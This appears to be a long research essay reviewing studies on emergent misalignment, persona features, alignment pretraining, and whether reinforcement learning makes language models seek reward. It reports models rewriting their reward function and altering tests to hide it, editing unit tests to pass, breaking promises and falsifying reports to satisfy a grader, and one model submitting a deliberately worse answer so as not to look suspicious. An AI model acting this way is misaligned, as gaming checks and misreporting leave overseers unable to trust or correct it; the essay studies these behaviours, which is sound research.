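In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a result that most researchers had not expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers. Each answer had a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to answer unrelated questions badly. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, chose leading Nazis as dinner guests, and said that AI should enslave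 humans.

The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Roughly 5% to 40% of answers were bad, depending on the question. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests included a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found that the effect did not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with right and wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on right answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than comically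 wrong advice.

They also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the model could hardly have learned a new character in detail from it. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that training had drawn on something the model already contained. In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained models sometimes mentioned DAN or a "bad boy" persona.

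A simpler explanation is that the network has one general representation of badness, and training on bad code strengthens it. That could account for much of what Wang and colleagues saw, but not for a later experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model to name birds using obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then gave the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and 38 as the number of US states. The old bird names aren't bad, but they are evidence of when a text was written, and training on them seems to have changed the model's estimate of that date.

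Mathew Khoriaty found a related effect without training anything. He gave a base model, Llama 405B, an imaginary forum where one user kept posting insecure code, and measured how often that user's other posts were sexist. The rate was 21%, against 7% when the code was secure. For a second user on the same forum, who had posted no insecure code, the rate was 16%. The second user's increase was not quite statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two users, so the model may have been predicting from the kind of forum more than from the kind of person posting. This fits "Simulators", which covered settings and processes as well as characters, better than it fits later accounts that mention only personas.

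### What an answer implies about its author

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this reasoning into a general rule with their persona selection model. To predict the effect of training on a particular answer, they ask what sort of character would give that answer in that situation. Training should make the Assistant, the character that post-training refines, more like that character.

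Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how a narrow lesson could have a broad effect. Suppose the Assistant might be one of three characters, each with its own chance of writing insecure code when nobody asked for it. The numbers here are invented.

| | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing insecure code unasked | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
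| Probability at the start | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After one insecure answer | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| After two | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| After three | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The third-last figure in the malicious column is that character's starting probability times its chance of writing the insecure answer (0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006), divided by the sum of the same product for all three characters (0.006 + 0.019 + 0.012 = 0.037). For two independent answers, the starting probability is multiplied by the chance twice, so the malicious character's share becomes 0.0036 out of 0.00758, or about 0.47. A malicious character is unpleasant on many subjects, so the model's answers about dinner guests change along with its code.

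Now suppose the prompt asks for insecure code. All three characters will write it about equally often, so the answer is almost no evidence of which one wrote it. If the helpful and careless characters comply 90% of the time and the malicious one 95%, two insecure answers raise the probability of malice only from 1% to about 1.1%. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, where they keep the bad answers in the training set but rewrite the requests to ask for them. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained this way on insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

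Inoculation can also be explained without characters. Log-loss is about 3.9 for an answer the model gave a probability of 0.02, and about 0.11 for one it gave 0.9. If the request already makes insecure code likely, the loss is low and training changes the network less. This does not explain why, without such a request, the change spreads to unrelated subjects.

The arithmetic also suggests that mixing good and bad answers in a training set should produce thresholds, because each good answer is evidence against the careless and malicious characters. With the invented numbers, the helpful character best explains a long series of answers until about 11% of them are insecure, and the malicious character best explains it from about 45%. Wang and colleagues did find thresholds when they varied the mixture. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took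 75%.

Taken literally, though, the calculation predicts a larger change than the one observed. Each insecure answer doubles the odds of malice over carelessness, so after ten answers malice would be more than 99% probable, and after 6,000 the helpful character would be gone. But the models that Betley and colleagues trained still gave acceptable answers most of the time. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply updates a model's beliefs about who is writing.

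If post-training works by supplying evidence about a character, then plain statements about the character should also change how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe two experiments that tested this. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the training set contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds a particular kind of note to its code only during evaluations. It then added the notes when it was told, or could work out, that someone was evaluating it. These results are hard to explain if an assistant is just a collection of rewarded habits, because nobody had rewarded the behaviour or shown the model an example of it.

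### Looking for characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature to the language model's activity while it writes.

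One feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it was also active on jailbreaks that give the model a persona. Adding it to the normal GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Most of the other nine features with the strongest effects involved sarcasm, satire or fiction. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still passed every behavioural test at that level.

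The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it, and a similar number of correct answers about health worked nearly as well. That would be surprising if the training had given the model new aims, but not if it had made an existing character more likely to appear.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to their likely origin. In four models that anyone can download, they found that bad training strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a public pretraining dataset for text connected with these features, and repeatedly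 found stories about villains and domination.

Marks and colleagues collect similar evidence about the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base model, before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy", and each direction was involved whether prompting or training had brought out the trait. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features existed only in the post-trained model.

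This is good evidence that assistants are made largely from characters learned in pretraining. It is not evidence for the stronger claim that the network runs a working model of the world, because any good predictor of stories with villains would need a feature for how villains talk. Marks and colleagues add that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, current tools would make the continuity between pretraining and post-training look greater than it is.

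### Changing what a model reads about AI

Many of the AIs in a model's pretraining text are villains, such as HAL 9000 or the deceptive systems that safety researchers describe. If the Assistant is a character who knows it is an AI, it may behave like them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

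The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and tested whether any effect extended beyond those situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

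| Text about AI | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI is the cleanest of these tests, because none of that text was written to match the questions. Removing it cut misaligned choices by nearly a third on the first set of questions and by almost half on the second, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models more likely to choose misaligned options. Adding stories about good AIs had a much larger effect, while adding stories about bad ones had a small effect that didn't spread to other situations.

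All four models then had the same post-training. Given a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about good AIs did so 9% of the time. But the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout pretraining now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Marks and colleagues summarise the study as showing that descriptions of malign AIs lead to more malign assistants, but after post-training this was true only for some ways of adding the documents.

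The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The researchers trained each version only once because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. An effect as large as the drop from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be.

The study also found that reading about good AIs did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. The three-character example shows why it might not. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice over helpfulness by 30 (0.6 divided by 0.02), so a single one would more than cancel a tenfold improvement in the starting odds. But a supporter of the persona view could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

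### Who expected these results?

Jan Betley and Daniel Tan, who both worked on the insecure-code experiment, later told a supporter of simulator theory that they had read "Simulators" but that it had not guided them. They came across the odd result while running many experiments, and it surprised them. Before submitting the paper, the team informally asked other alignment researchers whether they would have expected the result, and most said no.

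The supporter, who wrote a long two-part defence of the theory on LessWrong in 2026, called it well supported and saw this testimony as a point in its favour. The supporter argued that Betley and Tan had confirmed the theory without trying to, as a naturalist uninterested in Darwin might still collect specimens that support evolution. That is a fair point about bias, but the testimony also shows that people can know the theory well without expecting one of its most striking supposed consequences. The supporter admitted that nobody using the theory had published the effect first, although they could have run the experiments at least a year earlier.

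The supporter also claimed to have foreseen emergent misalignment in *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, thirteen months before the experiment. The relevant passage argues that a base model has learned every human trick of flattery and deceit, so reinforcement learning will make a trick more common whenever the assistant tries it and a grader falls for it. This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't say that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area will make it behave badly elsewhere. The 2026 commentary on the passage adds that step, saying that nobody is a psychopath on only one subject.

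The post comes closer in another part, which describes a hypothetical case where someone fine-tunes a base model on all of 4chan, a forum known for trolling, and then gives it the start of an academic paper. It says the trolling might carry over into the paper. However, it lists this as one of three likely outcomes, and 4chan is not a narrow training set.

The post was more accurate in a forecast that its author did not mention when claiming credit. It called training an assistant to say that it is an AI "an extremely bad idea", because stories about artificial people nearly always end in deceit or rebellion and the model would draw on them. Two years later, Tice and colleagues found that models trained on less text about AI made fewer misaligned choices. But the post also predicted that a model hiding a bad goal during training would gradually lose it. According to a note later added to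 the post, "Sleeper Agents" tested this prediction and detected no such loss.

The supporter thought that the "bad boy" in o3-mini's reasoning made the theory a thousand times more likely than chance. But the theory should be compared with other theories of what training does, not with chance. One alternative is that training strengthens a general representation of badness. If so, a model that had learned to give bad answers might well describe itself as bad too.

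Tice and colleagues come closest to the kind of test Lakatos asked for. They did not know the results in advance, and they credit four writers, including janus, with heavily influencing their interest in the question and parts of their experimental design. Their specific hypothesis is that writing about misaligned AI can make AI misaligned. They call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term they take from another of the four, Alex Turner, who wrote the reward essay.

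### What the Assistant does not explain

Some language model behaviour looks unlike that of a person or a fictional character. Marks and colleagues cite models that are good at mathematics but state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Other researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to imagine a character who would be persuaded by them.

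Marks and colleagues compare these cases to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may want the character to make a mistake, or may not know the boiling point, but neither would show that the novelist had stopped writing a character. They think the odd behaviour of models similarly reflects the limits of the network doing the simulating. This is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can count human-like behaviour as a success and alien behaviour as a failed attempt. Supporters could make the explanation testable by predicting which oddities should disappear as networks become more capable.

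Other results suggest that post-training changes more than the Assistant character. In one experiment, a user says that a coin toss will decide whether the assistant gets a simple probability question or a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability across 50 versions of the test. Text prediction alone gives no reason to expect a model to favour the result that the Assistant would prefer.

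This raises the question of whether anything other than the Assistant pursues goals. Forum users often draw the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those aims. In the post *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* (March 2023), the user Robert_AIZI suggested that there might be only masks. Marks and colleagues call the opposite extreme from the shoggoth view the operating system view, in which the network runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

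They also describe a position in between. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies, or it might learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although no character in it is lying. Similarly, a mechanism that chose characters by how long they kept users talking could pursue engagement without any character wanting it. Someone who examined only the Assistant's personality would miss both the deception and the pursuit of engagement.

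Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles the matter. Without chat formatting, post-trained models mostly still behave like base models. Claude Opus 4.6, given only a request for a poem about cats, treated the request as text inside a programming file and completed the file. If a hidden agent were in control, one might expect more consistent behaviour outside the chat. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when it has to continue a document giving instructions for making anthrax, even with no Assistant in the text.

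The balance may change as developers use more reinforcement learning. Programs such as AlphaZero learn to pursue victory from random starting parameters, with no human text to supply a character, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. A language model can already play many characters before post-training, and Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse them because that is easier than building something new. It is still unclear how much post-training adds. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

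In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, a critic who had often talked to janus argued that the simulator picture works well for base models but less well after post-training. The critic said that post-training was no longer short compared with pretraining, as it had been a year or two earlier, and that enough reinforcement learning creates new machinery in the network instead of turning existing parts up or down. Others replied that nobody could yet examine a network closely enough to show this, and that new machinery might itself be built out of old characters. The study by Tice and colleagues can't settle the dispute, because its post-training used examples and preferences between answers but not the reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions that leading developers now rely on.

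Marks and colleagues say that their model did not become a noticeably worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. This is their impression from working with the systems daily rather than a measurement. The entropy experiments by G. and Lindsey give some reason to doubt it, because the effect they found grew with the size of the language model. If they are right that the effect marks a shift away from simulation, the distinction between simulator and character is weakest in the largest models.

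## Have trained models turned out to seek reward?

If enough reinforcement learning can give a language model new aims, reward is an obvious candidate for one of them. Turner forecast in 2022 that reward would not become a trained system's main aim, and by 2026 several groups had tested language models for signs that it had. His essay's other two claims are not forecasts. One is that it is not true by definition that a trained agent wants reward, and the other is that a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement, not a statement of goals.

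### Earning reward without aiming at it

A single policy that earns reward without aiming at it is enough to refute the claim that agents want reward by definition. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, describes the extreme case, a policy that has memorised a good action for every situation in its training. Højmark and colleagues give a more realistic example, a coding model that always marks difficult tests as skipped and never considers how its work is scored.

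Training may also leave a policy earning much less reward than it could. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that could keep using a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer, which was sometimes the better choice. When 1 in 23 decisions in the text they had learned from was a switch, reinforcement learning taught them to switch in 9 of 10 runs and closed 83% of the gap between the base model's reward and the best possible. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, and the small probability that the base model had given the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half.

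This supports Turner's point that an algorithm cannot reinforce an action that never happens, but one run shows its limits. In that run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the experiment's rules, yet the probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because learning from the other rules carried over. So keeping a reward button away from a robot during training may not prevent training from making the robot likely to press it.

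No experiment can refute the claim about reward functions, but we can ask whether it leads to useful research. Several studies from late 2026 treat reward much as biologists treat natural selection, and examine which traits it makes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from biology, which splits the change in a trait's average value in a population into selection and transmission. Selection depends on how closely the trait is associated with success, while transmission covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

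Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and 60% of the answers with the trait are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. If training copies answers in proportion to their success and changes nothing else, the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody rewarded the trait itself. In one of the study's experiments, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. They held the features' scores fixed so that only selection could change the averages. A feature that accompanied correct answers at the start became stronger on average, and one that accompanied wrong answers became weaker, though the size of the change was harder to predict. Turner had already argued, using the example of the red goal, that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it.

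### Access to the reward function

The most literal way to test Turner's forecast is to let a model edit the code that computes its reward. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2024. They first trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, at first by flattering a user's political views and finally by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a mock copy of its own training code. The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that would have exposed the change. A model that had not been trained on these tasks never rewrote the function in 100,000 trials.

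Turner later gave the count as 8 in 33,000, which is closer to the number of cover-ups than to the number of rewrites. The difference hardly affects his argument, because the model almost always left the reward function alone, even though the function was visibly broken and the researchers had led the model towards tampering one step at a time.

But the comparison with the other model suggests that training on milder forms of gaming can lead to tampering. The trials also measured how often the model tampered before it had received any reward for doing so. If the researchers had then rewarded the rare rewrites, the algorithm would have reinforced them.

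In August 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Vic Gillioz and Turner reported that rewarding only good outputs may not be enough to keep a model from learning to exploit flaws in how it is scored. They instructed a model to exploit flaws in how coding problems were scored, discarded every answer that did so, and trained the model on the remaining honest answers with the instruction removed. The trained model exploited such flaws more often than the original had. Although the answers were honest, the written reasoning that led to them focused on exploits more than usual, and training had strengthened that reasoning too.

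The experiment trained a model to imitate chosen answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and it measured specification gaming, so it doesn't show that a model came to value reward. It does support Turner's 2022 view that what a training update strengthens depends partly on the thinking behind an action.

### One behaviour, several motives

A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined an AI health coach whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The coach might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, or suggest sensible routines. The post's author replied that even the sensible coach could be a reward-seeker. An AI that seeks reward will give good advice if that earns it a high reward.

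Measurements of cheating have the same limitation. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and above 10% for models from several other developers. The low rates are good for users, but a model that wanted to please its graders and expected them to punish cheating would also do well on this benchmark.

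A model's written reasoning is more informative, though still ambiguous. Turner considered a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Turner's essay argued against only the last of these possibilities.

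Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, although the prompt did not mention one and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal activity that represented the grader. Suppressing this activity during training changed what the model did and lowered its reward, so the model made some use of what it knew about grading. Neither finding shows whether the models would have put satisfying the grader ahead of what their developers wanted.

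### Teaching a model what its grader wants

To find out whether a model sides with the grader or with the user or developer, researchers need a case where the two sides conflict. Describing such a case in the prompt is not enough, because the model may recognise it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward it for doing so.

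They therefore changed what models believed by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy of a model learned that its grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, while users preferred loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and subtracted the second copy's rate of using comprehensions from the first's. A positive difference meant that the model tended to follow its grader's preference over the users'.

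The documents had to describe conflicting grader and user preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might conclude that users shared it, and follow it to help them. The documents also never showed a model acting on anyone's preference, because the trained model might have just copied that behavior.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the difference was 81 percentage points when they set the grader against the user. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about the method.

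They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each version, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Conflicts between the other parties had similar results at every stage, so it is unlikely that later versions were just better at learning from documents.

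Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers repeated the test for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
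| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any of these documents. This rate hardly changed when the documents described OpenAI's leaders as strictly demanding honesty and the grader as rewarding finishing the task. When they instead described leaders who wanted the task done and a grader that rewarded honesty, the model almost stopped breaking its promise. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

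The method also gave the expected result on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On list comprehensions, the trained version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, training raised the average only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that this second model had picked up cheating less thoroughly.

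The o3 result is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to follow its grader. But it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

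This failure is hard to interpret. Olmo may not have had the kind or amount of training that produces the effect, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed a model's behaviour, and warned that this could explain a null result on a new model. Until someone finds the effect in a second developer's training run, it is too early to say that reinforcement learning generally produces it.

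The o3 results also don't show how finished products behave, since developers add safety training before release. One of the researchers who studied o3 wrote in a comment under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that they were unsure how much of the model's reasoning about reward this training removes and how much it hides, but thought the reasoning was "definitely not completely undone".

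### When training should favour reward-seeking

Since 2025, several researchers have asked under what conditions reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, rather than whether it does. In the behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, Redwood Research explains a trained model's motives by how much each pattern of thought leads to behaviour that training selects, and by how likely that pattern was from the start. A motive in this sense can be as small as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one, so seeking reward is one of many possible motives.

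The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a formula that combines the same two factors. Suppose that a share π of a model's attempts at a task show some behaviour, and that those attempts score higher than the others by g on average. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average. Attempts with the behaviour are then above average by (1 − π)g, and the rest are below average by πg. The first group pushes the model towards the behaviour, and the second pushes it away from the alternative. Each push is proportional to the size of the group, so together they give:

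rate of change of ln(π / (1 − π)) = 2 × k × g × π × (1 − π)

Here k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Under this formula, a rare behaviour spreads slowly at first even if it scores very well. If g stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%. One that starts in 0.1% takes more than nine times as long as one that starts in 1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this kind.

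The Beam researchers estimated the constant from one training run and compared the formula's predictions with the results of 318 runs. They found that a behaviour's starting frequency and advantage together predicted the outcome better than starting frequency alone. Whether Turner's forecast holds therefore depends heavily on how often a model thinks about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

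The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* sorts a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that do not. Each kind has its own chance of success, which improves with practice. With only one task, reasoning about reward can become dominant if it works better from the start or improves fast enough to catch up. With many tasks, the model practices reasoning about reward on all of them, but practices a habit that suits one task only on that task. In the paper's analysis, reasoning about reward can therefore start out very rare and still become dominant, as long as the training is varied enough.

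Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose a developer has enough for 10,000 training updates, split evenly across the kinds of task. A habit that suits only one kind gets 1,000 updates if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every task gets all 10,000 in both cases, if what it gains on one task carries over fully to the others. Seeking reward could be such a strategy, because every task has a reward.

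Turner considered this possibility in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, while reinforcing each specialised skill only on its own task. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

The argument from variety also applies to much besides reward. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic is useful on many tasks too, so varied training should favour ordinary skills that transfer well. The commenter also thought that seeking reward might not be worthwhile if it only works on top of the skill each task needs, since the model could put the same effort into that skill. The post's simulations assume that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, but whether it does is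 a large part of the question. Its author called several of the assumptions unrealistic and proposed testing them on models small enough for researchers to measure each quantity.

Models may also have motives closely related to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's January 2026 essay "Fitness-Seekers" describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, and argues that anyone who finds this plausible should take similar motives seriously too. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for the whole family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. It says the bad behaviour of current models increasingly looks like fitness-seeking, though the behaviour is still somewhat incoherent. A model could be fitness-seeking and still confirm Turner's forecast if it wanted to pass tests or look good and did not want the reward signal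 itself.

### What Turner withdrew and what he still predicts

Turner reviewed the essay in December 2025, before most of these studies came out. He stood by both claims that are not forecasts. He also thought the evidence at the time supported the forecast, citing the experiment by Denison and colleagues, but he considered reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022.

His main reason was that he had withdrawn one of his arguments. He had argued that an agent learns about reward too late for it to become a main aim, but a language model learns the concept before its reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In the Beam formula, the starting share may be small but isn't zero.

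He gave two further reasons. The first was that models are trained on text that describes clever AIs as always trying to get reward, and may act that way once they think of themselves as clever AIs. The second was that developers can steer models more easily than he had expected, so someone who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one, perhaps just by telling a model to pursue reward.

Turner still predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he set out what would prove him wrong. A published result must show a trained system that meets three conditions:

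- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task does not count.

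His second forecast was that nobody would show such behaviour to be independent of what models have read about AI. To prove him wrong, a result must meet all the conditions above and also either appear in a model that has never read about AI, persist after the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed, or come with a credible analysis that traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

No result has met the conditions of the first forecast. The table compares them with the three closest cases.

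| Condition | Model trained by Denison and colleagues | Late version of o3 | Redwood's cheating gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes reward over the task more than 70% of the time | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| Comes from standard reinforcement learning | No, the series of tasks led towards it | Largely | Largely, on tasks that allowed cheating |
| Tries to influence the reward signal | Yes, but rarely | Not tested | Arguably |

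The 87% figure for o3 can't be compared with the 70% mark because it measures a different choice. The model finished its task by breaking its promise, so it never had to give up the task to get the reward. The coding-style tests don't make a model choose between the task and the reward either, because a program can work equally well with loops or comprehensions.

In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text near the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. They report that the model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user and answered 4. They chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the two o3 versions they examined acted to satisfy a grader in 39% to 42% of cases. That is a high rate for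 models that nobody had told to please a grader, but it is well below 70%.

Redwood's cheating models are harder to classify because Turner's conditions depend on a distinction between gaming a task and tampering with reward, which is unclear in this case. The models' reward depended on passing unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, and the models learned to edit the files containing the tests. The edits could be seen as an unintended solution to a coding problem, which Turner's conditions exclude, but they also changed the mechanism that computes reward. Even if the edits count as tampering, nobody has reported offering these models a clear choice between reward and the task in varied settings.

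In one incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos came close to meeting the condition about deceiving whatever assigns the reward. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues cite this from Anthropic's own report on the model. The model was managing how it would look to a checker, but one incident cannot establish a reliable preference.

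The second forecast cannot be wrong if the first is right. Tice and colleagues have shown that developers can filter most discussion of AI out of a small model's training text. Researchers could put such a model through heavy reinforcement learning and then run the o3 tests on it. If it still came to side with its grader, text about AI could not be the main cause.

Turner's forecast therefore still holds under the conditions he set, but the o3 results weaken the view of training behind it. He had expected agents to have some weak, secondary interest in reward, which doesn't fit how the late version of o3 behaved. It followed its grader when this meant breaking a promise and defying its developer, and it did so more readily than the early version. A commenter on Turner's reassessment doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but thought that more training of the same kind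 could make models unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer.

Turner defined a reward optimizer by what an agent chooses, so an experiment that offered a model reward without the task, often enough and in enough settings, could settle whether the model is one. That would still leave open his forecast as he worded it in 2022, that agents would not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", because a model that wanted high scores only to avoid being retrained might make exactly the same choices as one that valued reward for its own sake. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use is meant to cover both kinds of model, since both act on their beliefs about the grader whenever a grader is present. The two kinds could behave differently once they believed that no grader could affect them any longer, and a developer would want to know before then which kind it had.

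## How much depended on who was speaking?

Readers first voted on the two essays more than two years before most of the relevant experiments came out. In 2022, someone who couldn't follow the mathematics of policy gradients, or had never used a base model, could still judge the author. Turner and janus were both well regarded among people working on alignment, though for different reasons, and neither was well known outside that group.

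### What readers knew about the authors

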